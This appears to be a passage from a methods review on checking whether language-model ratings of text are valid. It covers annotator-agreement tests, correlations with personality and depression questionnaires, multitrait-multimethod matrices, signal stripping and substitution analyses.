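Whether a model passes depends on the people who supplied the labels. The model in the example with Ann, Bo and Cy agreed with the majority on 80% of the messages, and it passed because the three raters split on half of them. If more careful raters had split on only 10 of the 100 messages, a model with the same 80% agreement would have differed from a unanimous panel on 18. Each person would have been closer than the model to the other two raters on 18 messages, and the model would have been closer on only two or three. It would have failed against all three people, even with the allowance of 0.2 meant for experts.

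Calderon and colleagues point out that inconsistent human raters make it harder to tell whether the model or a human rater is closer to the rest, so the model often fails for lack of evidence. But a researcher could deliberately choose weak raters to help a model pass, and the test can't fully prevent this. They therefore advise researchers to describe the raters, publish their labels and always report how well they agreed. If agreement is low, the allowance should be below 0.1 and the sample larger.

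Low agreement between human raters is also a problem for the AltRA-Test, because its margin grows as people disagree more. In simulations, a model that assigned labels at random passed only when human alpha was below 0.1. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when human alpha is at least 0.2, and reporting alpha with the result. Human alpha was below 0.2 in five of their 20 datasets. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 datasets with at least one prompt, so at least one of those datasets had an alpha below 0.2, where a pass means very little.

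A model can also pass the alternative annotator test by giving nearly every text the most common label. In one of Calderon and colleagues' datasets, experts gave the top score of 5 in 89% of their ratings of summaries' factual consistency. Mistral 7B, a small model, passed on consistency but failed on the other three qualities. It was the only model that gave 5s for consistency about as often as the experts did, but across all four qualities its scores correlated only 0.12 with theirs. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving more weight to texts with rare labels, which would stop a model from passing just because one label is common.

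Both tests can also hide disagreement with a minority of raters. In a simulation by Omar and colleagues, the raters formed two groups with different views. When one group was much larger, a model that faithfully followed the smaller group rarely passed, while a model that ignored the smaller group often passed. This is reasonable if the aim is to reproduce the judgment that most raters share, but it could ruin a study of offensive language if the smaller group is made up of the people the language targets.

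Omar and colleagues looked for this problem in real data, using 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people had rated for safety. With their best prompts, four models passed when the test drew labels from all the raters. They then repeated the test within 13 groups defined by age, education, gender or race, and only Gemma 3 12B passed in every group. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra each failed only among Latinx raters, while GPT-5.6 Luna failed among Latinx raters and in two other groups.

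These failures are weak evidence of a real difference between the groups. All of them were narrow, and a model is more likely to fail at least one of 13 tests by chance than to fail a single test. Omar and colleagues recommend testing each group separately when a study needs to represent every group, and allowing for the number of tests before drawing conclusions about any single group. Each group needs about 100 texts, with at least three labels per text. Calderon and colleagues suggest other adjustments for subjective tasks, such as giving more weight to raters from minority groups or to texts that only one person flagged.

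Some studies measure disagreement among raters. For these studies, a model that always gives the majority's answer would be a bad replacement for a human rater, even though it would score perfectly on the alternative annotator test. Omar and colleagues offer a version of their test that a model fails if it raises agreement too much, but this version needs far more data. In simulations with 300 texts, only about half of the models that were exactly as noisy as the human raters passed.

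Passing either test also doesn't show that a model can replace the whole panel. The AltRA-Test replaces one label in three, and the alternative annotator test compares the model with one person at a time, so neither accounts for the benefit of averaging several people's ratings.

Neither test can detect errors that the model shares with the raters, as Omar and colleagues acknowledge about theirs. If all the raters in the speed-dating study that Pita discusses mistook negation for rejection, a model that made the same mistake could pass easily, while a model that understood the conversations correctly would lose points for every disagreement. Adding more raters of the same kind wouldn't reveal the error. Researchers need evidence from outside the panel, such as a recorded outcome.

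## Comparing model scores with questionnaires and clinical scales

A questionnaire completed by the writer of a text can draw on information that a panel of readers doesn't have. Readers and a model scoring the same diary work from the same text, so in principle their scores could match perfectly. The diarist also knows how she slept last week, what she left out, and how she usually feels. A model's score could therefore differ from her score on a depression questionnaire even if the model interpreted the diary correctly.

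Suppose that, across many people, scores from the best possible reading of their diaries correlate 0.5 with the severity of their depression, and their questionnaire scores correlate 0.9 with it. If the errors in the two are unrelated, the diary scores would correlate 0.5 × 0.9, or 0.45, with the questionnaire scores. That is the highest correlation any reader of the diaries could achieve with the questionnaire, though the same figure might be disappointing between a model and trained readers of the same diaries.

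Questionnaires also contain errors, because people misjudge themselves and some choose answers that flatter them. These studies therefore test only whether a model can recover what people report about themselves.

### Personality and mental health from diaries

*Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text* (Wright, Ringwald and colleagues, 2026) tested how well seven commercial models score people on the Big Five personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The models got no scored examples to learn from, which is what "zero-shot" means. One sample recorded whatever was on their minds, and another kept daily video diaries. The models' scores agreed with people's own questionnaire answers about as well as acquaintances' reports usually do, or better. The average of the models' scores agreed best.

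The University of Michigan's *Say what's on your mind*, a public summary of a study with a little over 160 participants, suggests that AI may understand people better than their close family and friends do. But it also says that the study did not test the models against judgments by friends or family, and that the benchmark came from other research. Agreement with self-report also can't show who understands a person better, because a friend who notices a fault that the person denies will agree less with that person's questionnaire.

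Much of the same team then scored mental health problems. In *Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries*, Ringwald, Taxali and colleagues (2026) asked 108 adults to talk for about a minute each day about the day's most significant event. On average, each person recorded 15 diaries, totaling roughly 1,800 words. Six models scored the transcripts for five kinds of problem, and the researchers averaged the models' scores. Each evening the participants also rated themselves on 81 statements, including one about having worried about being abandoned.

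| Measures compared | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Diary scores and daily self-ratings, between people | 0.42 |
| Diary scores and a questionnaire from the start of the study, between people | 0.28 |
| Diary scores and daily self-ratings, day to day within a person | 0.28 |
| Self-reports and reports by others, in earlier research | 0.43 to 0.45 |

Ringwald and colleagues conclude that the models' scores matched people's views of themselves as closely as judgments by friends, family and clinicians do. The evidence is good, but less exact than the two nearly identical figures suggest. With 108 people, a single correlation of 0.42 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.25 to 0.56. The researchers also estimated the correlation with a statistical model that separates each person's usual level from daily ups and downs, which removes some random error that the earlier studies may not have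 removed. The participants came from the same sample as the video diaries in Wright and colleagues' study, so the two results are not independent.

The drop from 0.42 to 0.28 shows how much timing can matter. The diaries and the daily ratings covered the same days, while the first questionnaire measured people's general tendencies.

Agreement also depended on what people talked about. Trainee clinical psychologists had interviewed everyone at the start, and the diary scores for negative emotion correlated 0.54 with the interview ratings. For antagonism, which includes hostile and manipulative behavior, the correlation was below 0.15. People's own daily ratings of antagonism correlated no more strongly with the interview ratings, so the models weren't the only problem. But the models' antagonism scores also indicated milder behavior than the self-ratings did. Ringwald and colleagues suggest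 that people admit to such behavior when a survey asks about it but don't mention it when describing their day.

### Results for different constructs

In *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (November 2026), Ye, Huo and colleagues compared current models on five datasets that pair people's writing with their self-reports. They also tested Chiron, a model they had trained for psychological measurement. Chiron's scores come directly from its internal state, while the general-purpose models write a number.

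| Construct and text | Chiron | GPT-6 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety, writing about the pandemic | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Anger, writing about the pandemic | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Empathic concern, written reactions | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Depression, Romanian texts | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Anxiety, Romanian texts | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
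| Depression, students' texts | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| Extraversion, Reddit posts | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| Neuroticism, Reddit posts | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Agreeableness, Reddit posts | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| Openness, Reddit posts | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Conscientiousness, Reddit posts | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.15 |

Scores differ much more between datasets than between models. Every model did best on anxiety in writing about the pandemic, probably because people were describing the same worries they then rated. Reddit posts can be about anything, and few of them reveal how tidy the writer is. Averaged over the five datasets, Chiron reached 0.39 and GPT-6 Sol 0.35. Chiron's training data apparently included other people from the same datasets, which would have helped it, and GPT-6 Sol's average leaves out 127 requests that it refused.

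Here too, model scores can correlate well with a questionnaire but have large errors in level. On depression in the Romanian texts, GPT-6 Sol ranked people better than Chiron did, but its average error was equivalent to 7.2 points on a questionnaire that runs from 0 to 27, compared with 3.6 for Chiron. The scoring scale, which ran from −1 to 1, may explain part of this error. Its midpoint corresponds to 13.5 points on the questionnaire, which clinicians call moderate depression. A model that answered 0 because a text contained no evidence either way would have rated a healthy writer as moderately depressed.

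Ye and colleagues also consider the models biased because their scores vary less than people's self-reports. GPT-6 Sol's conscientiousness scores had only 31% of the spread of the self-reports. But scores should vary somewhat less when the evidence is weak. The predictions with the smallest squared error have a spread equal to the correlation times the spread of the self-reports, which here would be 19% of the self-reports' spread. Stretching the scores to match the spread of the self-reports would make them look more realistic but increase the error.

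### How much the text can carry

Better models' scores of social media posts do not obviously agree more closely with questionnaires. Peters and Matz (2023) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 score Facebook status updates, and the correlations with self-reported traits averaged 0.29 (range 0.22 to 0.33). GPT-6 Sol is far more capable, but its correlations for the Reddit users ranged from 0.19 to 0.31. The people and questionnaires differed, so this is not a clean comparison. *Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models* found similar correlations for two other models' scores of Facebook activity, from 0.18 to 0.31, even after correction for error in the questionnaire.

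Model scores seem to agree more closely with questionnaires when the text comes from a conversation meant to reveal personality. In *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026), a chatbot asked people follow-up questions when their answers were unclear, and the correlations with a 50-item questionnaire ranged from 0.38 to 0.58. *Mind Reading or Misreading?* (2025) describes an earlier study in which conversations designed for assessment gave average correlations of about 0.44 to 0.45, while conversations with an ordinary assistant gave the lowest correlations. Researchers who can still choose what to ask people may improve their results more by asking better questions than by using a better model.

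Hong, Potteiger and Zapata (2026), in *The signal is the ceiling*, tried to measure how much the text itself limits a model's accuracy. They used 9,961 surveys in which baseball fans rated their overall experience of a game from 0 to 10 and explained the rating in their own words. GPT models predicted each rating from the explanation alone. With a generic prompt, GPT-4.1 came within one point of the fan's rating 67% of the time. A prompt that said not to penalize isolated complaints raised this to 69%, and the newer GPT-5.2 did no better than 67% with that prompt.

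The kind of text made a much larger difference. The best combination came within one point of the fan's rating for 86% of comments with only positive keywords, but for 44% of those with only negative ones. Most of the large errors were underestimates. One fan wrote that the game was exciting and the team had won, but complained about a very unpleasant experience with a vendor. The fan gave a rating of 8, and the model predicted 4. The comment doesn't show how the fan weighed the win against the experience with the vendor.

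The share of predictions within one point of the fan's rating is a poor measure for these data, because most fans gave high ratings. By the paper's own counts, a program that answered 9 every time would be within one point for about 65% of fans, nearly as often as the best model. But its mean absolute error would be about 2.0 points, compared with 1.2 for the model, so the model got a good deal of information from the comments. The gap in accuracy between positive and negative comments is probably inflated too, because happy fans' ratings bunch at the top of the scale and are easier to guess.

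Hong and colleagues, whose company's platform ran the models, conclude that part of the gap can't be closed because the missing information isn't in the text. That is very plausible for the fan with the vendor. But testing two prompts and three models from one company can't show where the limit is. A more direct test would be to have people read the comments and guess the ratings. If attentive readers also guessed 4, the comment would be missing the information, but if they guessed 8, the model would have missed something in it.

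Training a model on some of the questionnaire scores is another way to test whether the text contains information that a zero-shot model misses. *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* found that zero-shot scores agreed least with self-reports and fine-tuned scores agreed most. The difference was large in *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models* (Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026), whose interviews with 518 people averaged almost 3,000 words. GPT-5 mini's zero-shot scores correlated between −0.09 and 0.16 with self-reported traits. After fine-tuning on 80% of the interviews, GPT-4.1 mini reached a correlation of about 0.7 for conscientiousness on the rest, though it still failed on openness.

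Unreliable questionnaires explain little of the zero-shot failure. Zhu and colleagues measured each trait with only two questions, and the reliability for conscientiousness was 0.69. Correcting for this unreliability raises the zero-shot correlation only from 0.16 to 0.19.

The fine-tuned result is less trustworthy than it looks. The participants came from five studies, which covered firefighters, patients with multiple sclerosis, people recovering from injury or trauma, students, and other adults. Interviewers asked each group about its own circumstances, so if the groups' average scores differed, a model could have done well just by recognizing which group a person belonged to. In a side test, a simpler method predicted conscientiousness slightly better when trained on 82 people than on 414, which would make sense if it only had a simple group difference to learn.

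### Stable scores that didn't match the survey

The clearest failure so far is reported in *Reproducibility is not construct validity* (Batzdorfer and Santagiustina, 2026), which used the European Commission's public consultation on regulating AI, held in several rounds in 2020 and 2021. Companies, business associations, public authorities, campaign groups, academics and citizens sent in 857 submissions. For 348 of these, the same stakeholder had also answered survey questions, on a scale from 0 to 5, about concern about safety, concern about rights, and the importance of being able to explain what an AI system does.

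Batzdorfer and Santagiustina had Qwen3.5, a large open model, score each submission from 0 to 5 on the same three subjects, and repeated this five times. The table gives the intraclass correlation between runs and the correlation with the survey answers. The confidence intervals come from the standard approximation for 348 cases.

| Subject | Agreement between runs | Correlation with the survey | 95% interval |
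|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 0.995 | 0.03 | −0.08 to 0.13 |
| Rights | 0.996 | 0.18 | 0.07 to 0.28 |
| Explainability | 0.994 | 0.10 | −0.01 to 0.20 |

The model's safety score for a submission barely predicted how concerned its author said they were in the survey. The average scores from the two sources also differed by about one standard deviation, and Lin's concordance coefficient was at most 0.08.

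Random error in the survey answers can't plausibly explain this. A true correlation of 0.5 on rights would drop to 0.18 only if the reliability of the answers were about 0.12, which is close to answering at random. A narrow range of answers could have lowered the correlations further. People who respond to a consultation on AI are likely to be concerned about it, and Batzdorfer and Santagiustina acknowledge that many may have answered near the top of the scale.

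A more obvious problem was that the prompt and the survey asked different questions. The prompt asked whether the text talked about safety risks, accidents or reliability, and told the model to give a 0 if it didn't. The survey asked how concerned the stakeholder was. A hospital that was extremely worried about safety but used its submission to discuss patient privacy would get a 5 in the survey and a 0 from the model.

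Batzdorfer and Santagiustina then rewrote the prompt to ask the model to predict the survey answers, with a description of each point on the scale and some examples. The correlations were still only 0.05 to 0.16. They take this as a sign that the problem has a more fundamental cause than the prompt. They may well be right, but they still instructed the model to give a 0 for any subject that the text didn't mention and to ignore what kind of organization had written it. A model following those instructions would give the worried hospital a 0 again. The study also used only one model, so it doesn't show how well the survey answers could be predicted from the submissions.

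### An invalid measure of attitudes, or a valid measure of public expression

One interpretation is that the scores are invalid. A researcher who used them to study which stakeholders worry about AI safety would be analyzing something almost unrelated to the worries those stakeholders reported, yet the agreement of 0.995 between runs would make the data look excellent. This interpretation is hard to dispute if the scores are meant to replace the survey.

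Batzdorfer and Santagiustina prefer a different interpretation, that the scores measure how strongly stakeholders express concern in public. Regulators, competitors and customers can read a submission, so an organization may have reasons to stress a risk there that it rates as moderate in a survey. Under this interpretation, neither the scores nor the survey ratings can be used as the correct answers for checking the other.

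Their main evidence is that the gap between text and survey scores differs between groups. They standardized both sets of scores, averaged them across the three subjects, and subtracted each stakeholder's survey score from the text score. Business associations had an average gap of +1.00, so their submissions expressed much more concern, relative to other stakeholders, than their survey answers did. Public authorities had an average gap of −0.70, though there were only 15 of them. The average gaps for academics, campaign groups and citizens were slightly negative, and none was clearly different from zero.

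This pattern is weaker evidence than it seems, because it could appear even if the text scores meant nothing. Suppose the model had scored every submission at random. If business associations reported less concern in the survey than other groups, subtracting their low survey scores would still produce a positive gap. Differences in text length could also produce a gap. A trade association's lawyers may write twenty pages that touch on every subject, while a citizen writes two paragraphs about one. Batzdorfer and Santagiustina accept that differences in genre and expertise could produce similar gaps, and don't claim to have shown that anyone exaggerated on purpose.

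The second reading is still reasonable, but it needs to be tested separately by comparing the scores with trained readers' ratings of how much concern each submission expresses. High agreement with those ratings would not make the scores a better measure of what stakeholders reported in the survey.

### Planning the comparison

Most of these problems are easier to prevent than to repair. The prompt should have the model score the same thing the questionnaire measures, described in nearly the same words. If the questionnaire measures how strongly people feel about something, the model shouldn't score how often they mention it. The prompt should also include an answer for texts that contain no evidence, separate from a score of 0. The paper can then report how many people the model could score and the agreement for those people.

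The text and the questionnaire should cover the same period. A questionnaire about the past two weeks calls for writing from those two weeks, and one about lifelong habits calls for writing from many different occasions.

The model score and the questionnaire should also reflect the same person's point of view. Ringwald and colleagues told the models to respond as if they were the participant, which suits a comparison with self-reports. If a model is supposed to judge how someone comes across, reports by acquaintances are the better standard. For organizations, researchers should check who produced each text, since a committee may have drafted the submission and a single employee filled in the survey.

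The researcher also needs to know how well established methods agree with the questionnaire. The most convincing benchmark comes from the same participants, for instance from a questionnaire that a friend fills in about each of them. Published figures are easier to obtain and can serve instead if they concern the same trait and were calculated in a similar way. At a minimum, the model should match the questionnaire better than a crude guess based on text length or on the average for each participant's group.

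The researcher should decide what counts as failure before seeing the results. Suppose acquaintances' reports typically correlate a little over 0.4 with self-reports, and the researcher decides that anything below 0.30 is too low to be useful. The measure passes if the whole 95% confidence interval is above 0.30 and fails if the whole interval is below it. Otherwise the study is inconclusive. By this rule all three of Batzdorfer and Santagiustina's scores fail, since the interval that reaches highest, the one for rights, ends at 0.28. A correlation of 0.42 from 108 people would be inconclusive. If the true correlation is 0.42, a study needs about 410 people for the measure to have an 80% chance of passing.

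If researchers respond to a failure by adjusting the prompt until the scores match the questionnaire, they have built in the match themselves. Batzdorfer and Santagiustina deliberately avoided this for that reason. Testing the final prompt on new people guards against matches that arise by chance, but as they point out, a score can predict new people's questionnaire answers well and still not measure the construct.

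## Testing whether the score measures the intended concept and not a related one

A model's politeness scores can correlate with human ratings even if the model is partly scoring formality, because polite messages tend to be formal. But some messages are polite and casual, like "You're a star, thanks so much!!", and others are formal and rude, like "Payment is due by noon, as any competent person would know". If a validation sample contains few messages like these, a good correlation doesn't show which quality the model scored.

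### Two qualities, each measured in two ways

Campbell and Fiske's multitrait-multimethod matrix is a table of correlations designed for this problem. It needs at least two traits, each measured by at least two methods. In this invented example, people and a model rate the same messages for politeness and formality. The diagonal gives the reliability of each measure, and the convergent correlations are in bold.

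| | Politeness, people | Formality, people | Politeness, model | Formality, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politeness, people | 0.80 | | | |
| Formality, people | 0.30 | 0.80 | | |
| Politeness, model | **0.60** | 0.50 | 0.95 | |
| Formality, model | 0.50 | **0.60** | 0.85 | 0.95 |

Campbell and Fiske required more than the two convergent correlations to validate the scores. Each convergent correlation should be higher than the correlations between different traits measured by different methods, and here 0.60 is slightly higher than 0.50. It should also be higher than the correlations between different traits measured by the same method. The model's scores fail this condition badly, because its politeness scores correlate 0.85 with its formality scores and only 0.60 with people's politeness ratings. Finally, the traits should be related in a similar way whichever method measures them, but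 politeness and formality correlate only 0.30 in people's ratings, compared with 0.85 in the model's scores.

Random error explains little of the gap between 0.30 and 0.85, because correcting both figures for unreliability leaves them at 0.38 and 0.89. The most likely explanation is method variance, perhaps a halo effect from how well written each message is.

This matters most to a researcher who wants to separate the two qualities. Suppose each set of ratings has a standard deviation of 1, and the researcher subtracts formality from politeness to find messages that are unusually polite for their level of formality. The correlation between the model's differences and people's differences is

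(0.60 + 0.60 − 0.50 − 0.50) / √((2 − 2 × 0.30)(2 − 2 × 0.85))

which is about 0.31. The model can roughly identify polite messages and formal messages, but it is a poor guide to which messages are one without the other.

The human correlation of 0.30 may not be the true one, since people have halo effects too. Having different people rate each quality reduces that risk. If the model's correlation of 0.85 falls sharply when the researcher requests each score separately, it was probably high because both scores were requested in one answer. If it doesn't fall sharply, clearer definitions of the qualities may help.

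The matrix also requires ratings of both qualities on the same texts. Asirvatham and colleagues compared GPT's scores with human ratings of politeness and formality, but they used a different collection of texts for each quality, so their results can't be used to fill in the matrix.

They did run a simpler test of whether GPT can separate related concepts. GPT wrote 3,000 short posts, a third about clean energy, a third about plants and landscapes, and a third about animals. It then rated how "pro environment" and "pro nature" the posts were, with and without a narrow definition, using a separate run for each version. The table gives the average ratings.

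| Attribute | Clean energy posts | Plant and landscape posts | Animal posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro environment, clean energy only | 93 | 5 | 6 |
| Pro environment, no definition | 93 | 50 | 85 |
| Pro nature, plants and landscapes only | 11 | 86 | 31 |
| Pro nature, no definition | 78 | 92 | 93 |

GPT mostly kept the subjects apart when given definitions of the two attributes, which overlapped heavily without them. This was an easy test, because each post had one subject and GPT had written the posts. Real posts mix subjects, and averages for whole groups don't show how well the scores separate concepts within a group. Still, a narrower definition takes little effort to try when two scores correlate too highly.

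### Consistent answers to overlapping questions

In 2024, Simons and colleagues tried to measure three properties of the attitudes people express in tweets: how certain the author is, how important the issue is to the author, and how far the attitude rests on moral conviction. They adapted 19 statements from psychological questionnaires, such as "The author personally cares about this issue", and had a language model rate its agreement with each one after reading a tweet.

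If the model had distinguished the three properties, the statements should have formed three groups. Factor analysis, which groups statements whose answers rise and fall together, produced five. Three of the certainty statements, including one about the author being certain that their attitude is correct, grouped with the moral ones. The two negatively worded importance statements formed a group with only one of the other six, which looks like method variance from the wording.

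Simons and colleagues dropped seven statements and tested the other 12 on separate data. Internal consistency was good, with Cronbach's alpha, which is high when answers to questions about the same property agree, between 0.82 and 0.87. But the correlations between the scores for the three properties were also above 0.62. Cronbach's alpha doesn't detect this kind of overlap, since it would have been high for all three properties even if all 12 answers had reflected how emotional the tweet was.

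The next check used labels showing whether each tweet supported something, opposed it or took no stance. Authors who take a stance should hold stronger attitudes than those who don't. Supporters scored higher than authors with no stance on all three properties, even after the researchers accounted for how positive or negative the tweet sounded. Opponents scored slightly lower than authors with no stance, contrary to the prediction.

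Simons and colleagues suggest that the scores may measure something like the strength of positive evaluation. They also consider whether strong attitudes might lead people to speak up for things but not against them. The first explanation seems more likely, because opponents did score higher on a single plain question about whether the author felt strongly, though the effect was small. A newer model might separate the properties better, but good internal consistency wouldn't show that it had.

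### An accurate total with distorted parts

A total score can agree well with a questionnaire even when the scores that make it up are related in the wrong way. *Explaining GPTs' Schema of Depression* (Ganesan, Eijsbroek and colleagues, 2025) used paragraphs in which 955 people described whether they had been depressed over the past two weeks. These people had also completed the PHQ-9, a standard questionnaire that scores nine symptoms of depression from 0 to 3. GPT-4 and GPT-5 estimated all nine scores from each paragraph, and two psychology experts did the same for 209 of the paragraphs. The table gives correlations with the questionnaire for those 209 people.

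| Score | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Depressed mood | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Difficulty concentrating | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| Suicidal thoughts | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Unusual restlessness or slowness | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

GPT-4's totals correlated 0.81 with the experts' totals, which is excellent by the usual standards and close to the 0.83 correlation between the experts. Ganesan and colleagues then compared the correlations between symptoms in GPT-4's scores with those in the questionnaires. Most were similar, but in GPT-4's scores restlessness or slowness was more closely related to the other symptoms than in the questionnaires, and suicidal thoughts were less closely related.

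The prompt probably explains much of this. Its instructions were to score the symptoms that the paragraph mentioned, then estimate the rest from the severity of those. GPT-4 classified only 3% of the paragraphs as mentioning restlessness or slowness, but gave 47% of people a score above zero for it. So at least 43% of people got a positive score for a symptom they hadn't described. If GPT-4 based those scores on mood and loss of interest, they were bound to correlate with mood and loss of interest.

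GPT-4 scored suicidal thoughts much more conservatively. It gave 88% of people a zero, although only 60% had reported no such thoughts, and a cluster of scores at zero tends to lower correlations with other measures. GPT-4's scores correlated 0.75 with the questionnaire when the paragraph mentioned suicidal thoughts and 0.21 when it didn't.

The total score can still be accurate despite these problems because people's symptoms tend to rise and fall together, so a good estimate of mood is also a decent estimate of overall severity. But a researcher who used GPT-4's scores to study how symptoms relate to one another would partly be studying the associations GPT-4 makes between symptoms. The experts' agreement with GPT-4 couldn't reveal this problem because the experts had followed the same instructions. The prompt suited Ganesan and colleagues' purpose because they wanted to study those associations.

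### Removing the evidence and scoring again

A model makes a shortcut inference when it guesses the requested score from a correlated cue, such as by estimating an unmentioned symptom from someone's mood. Models might also do this without being told to. A model could rate a speech as pro-environment because the speaker belongs to a left-wing party, even if the speech barely mentions the environment.

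To test whether a score measures the intended attribute and not a related one, Asirvatham and colleagues used a method they call signal stripping. The researcher removes all the evidence for the attribute from the text, leaves the rest unchanged, and has the model score it again. The score should fall to about zero if the model relies on that evidence, but not if it relies on other cues.

In the first test, GPT wrote 1,000 campaign speeches for fictional Labour members of the British Parliament, with no environmental content, and 1,000 pro-environment paragraphs to add to them. The average pro-environment rating was 93.5 with the added paragraphs and 2.2 without them, a fall of 98%. The average left-wing rating fell only from 97.1 to 93.8, so the speeches still contained political cues that GPT could use.

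The second test used reports on how American counties regulate local businesses, which GPT had compiled by searching the web. Asirvatham and colleagues had GPT find and remove the environmental passages but left in the county's name and its other regulations, so GPT could still easily have guessed the environmental rules from the county's politics. Even so, GPT's ratings for restrictive environmental regulation fell by 81%, while its ratings for high business taxes, which should not have changed, moved by less than 10%. In a separate check, hiding the county's identity had no effect on the ratings.

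The 19% that remained could have come from shortcut inference or from environmental passages that GPT had failed to remove. Asirvatham and colleagues found such passages when they examined the data. They then had GPT rate how much environmental content was left in each report, and this explained much of what remained of the ratings. They used it to correct the original scores:

corrected score = original score − stripped score + δ × remaining content

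Here δ is the average number of points the stripped score rises for each extra point of remaining content. Suppose a county's original score is 60, its stripped score is 15, its remaining content is 20 and δ is 0.5. Under the formula, 10 of the 15 points (0.5 × 20) count as leftover evidence and the other 5 as shortcut inference, so the corrected score is 60 − 15 + 10 = 55.

The corrected scores correlated about 0.93 with the originals, and Asirvatham and colleagues conclude that shortcut inference is not a significant problem in practice. The correlation mostly shows that the correction was small, since the original score is part of the formula. The correction could also be too small. Strongly liberal counties may have more political cues and also more environmental rules, and so more leftover passages. Then δ would include some of the shortcut inference, and the formula would add it back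 to the score. Asirvatham and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem but consider it unlikely, because ratings fell steadily as they removed more of the environmental passages.

The tests are good evidence that GPT doesn't take the crudest shortcuts, but they are less informative about ambiguous texts, where it seems more likely to take one. A speech with no environmental content should clearly score zero, but the right score for a vague promise to "balance growth with the needs of the countryside" is less clear. GPT might score that promise higher in a Labour speech than in a Conservative one. A researcher could test this by putting the same ambiguous sentence into speeches from both parties and comparing the scores.

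Anyone who copies the method should have a person read a sample of the stripped texts and include a second attribute that ought to stay the same, as the business taxes did. Signal stripping works best for topics, which tend to occupy particular passages. Politeness runs through the wording of a whole message, so a researcher can instead rewrite messages to make them ruder but equally formal, have people confirm that the rewriting worked, and check that the model's politeness score falls while its formality score doesn't.

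### Using the model's score in place of the human one

Another approach is substitution analysis, in which the researcher repeats an analysis where human ratings are known to predict some outcome, replaces those ratings with the model's scores, and checks whether the result is the same. Much of this work concerns norms, the published average ratings of words or phrases that psychologists use to plan experiments. For example, people usually recognize familiar words faster, so a model's familiarity scores should predict recognition times about as well as human scores do.

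Conde and colleagues recommend running this analysis alongside the usual correlation. In their example, a model's familiarity ratings agreed with two human databases about as well as the databases agreed with each other.

But familiar words also tend to be common in writing, so the model may have been partly scoring frequency despite this agreement. To choose examples for fine-tuning, Conde and colleagues suggest collecting new human ratings for words whose estimated familiarity differs most from their frequency. These words would also make a good test of discriminant validity.

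Systematic errors can reveal that a score partly measures a related concept. Conde and colleagues describe earlier work by their co-author Sean Trott on GPT-4's ratings of how similar two words are. GPT-4 consistently rated opposites as too similar, and it did particularly poorly on pairs of concrete words. Opposites such as "hot" and "cold" are closely related in meaning without being similar, so the scores probably measured relatedness to some extent. They could still correlate highly with human ratings across a long list with few opposites, but they would be a bad choice for an experiment that compared opposites with synonyms.

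*Can GPT replace human raters?* (Mangiaterra, Al-Azary and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to metaphors. Three GPT models, all since surpassed, rated 687 metaphors in English and Italian, such as "Sarcasm is a knife". Some of the human ratings were already online when the models were trained, so recall may have increased the models' agreement with them. The table gives the rank correlations between human ratings and those of GPT-4o, the largest of the three.

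| Quality | English | Italian |
|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Imageability (how easily it evokes a mental picture) | 0.37 | 0.65 |
| Comprehensibility | 0.79 | not tested |

GPT-4o's ratings from two separate sessions correlated at 0.97 or higher for every quality, including English imageability, where agreement with people was weakest.

The substitution analyses used only Italian metaphors. In one experiment, people had to decide quickly whether each of 64 metaphors made sense. They responded faster to metaphors that other people had rated as familiar, and GPT-4o's familiarity ratings predicted the response times almost as well as the human ratings did. Ratings from GPT-3.5, the oldest model, didn't predict them at all.

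Another experiment measured the N400, a change in the brain's electrical activity about 400 milliseconds after a word appears, which reflects how people process its meaning. Familiarity ratings from both GPT-4o and humans predicted the response at electrodes toward the middle and back of the head, but only the human ratings predicted it at the front. Human imageability ratings predicted the response in both areas, while GPT-4o's predicted it in neither, even though they had a correlation of 0.65 with the human ratings.

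The failure of GPT-4o's imageability ratings to predict the response is weak evidence of a wider weakness with meanings that depend on the senses, although Mangiaterra and colleagues, who interpret the imageability results this way, may be right. The human imageability ratings had a t-statistic of 2.66 at the middle and back of the head, and a value of about 2 is usually needed for significance. GPT-4o's ratings had a correlation of 0.65 with the human ratings. If they predicted the response only through what they shared with the human ratings, their t-statistic would be around 0.65 × 2.66, or 1.7. Ratings with that correlation would probably have failed to show the effect even if their errors had nothing to do with the senses. Human imageability also stopped being significant when the analysis included other ratings of the metaphors.

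People rated conventional metaphors as highly familiar, while the models tended to rate them lower. Mangiaterra and colleagues suggest that the models distinguish more sharply than people do between literal and figurative language. If so, the models' familiarity scores partly measure how literal a phrase is.

A successful substitution analysis can't rule out this kind of confusion, because a related concept may predict the same outcome. In the invented politeness example, suppose the messages are requests and only their formality affects whether they get a reply. People's formality ratings correlate 0.40 with replies, and their politeness ratings correlate 0.12 (0.30 × 0.40) only because polite messages are often formal. If the model's politeness score is related to replies only through the two qualities people rated, its correlation with replies will be about 0.20.

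The model's politeness score would therefore predict replies better than the human politeness ratings, but only because it reflects formality more than they do. A researcher can detect this by adding people's formality ratings to the regression. With every variable in standard deviations, the coefficient for the model's politeness score is then (0.20 − 0.50 × 0.40) / (1 − 0.50²) = 0.

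## How shared training sources can produce agreement

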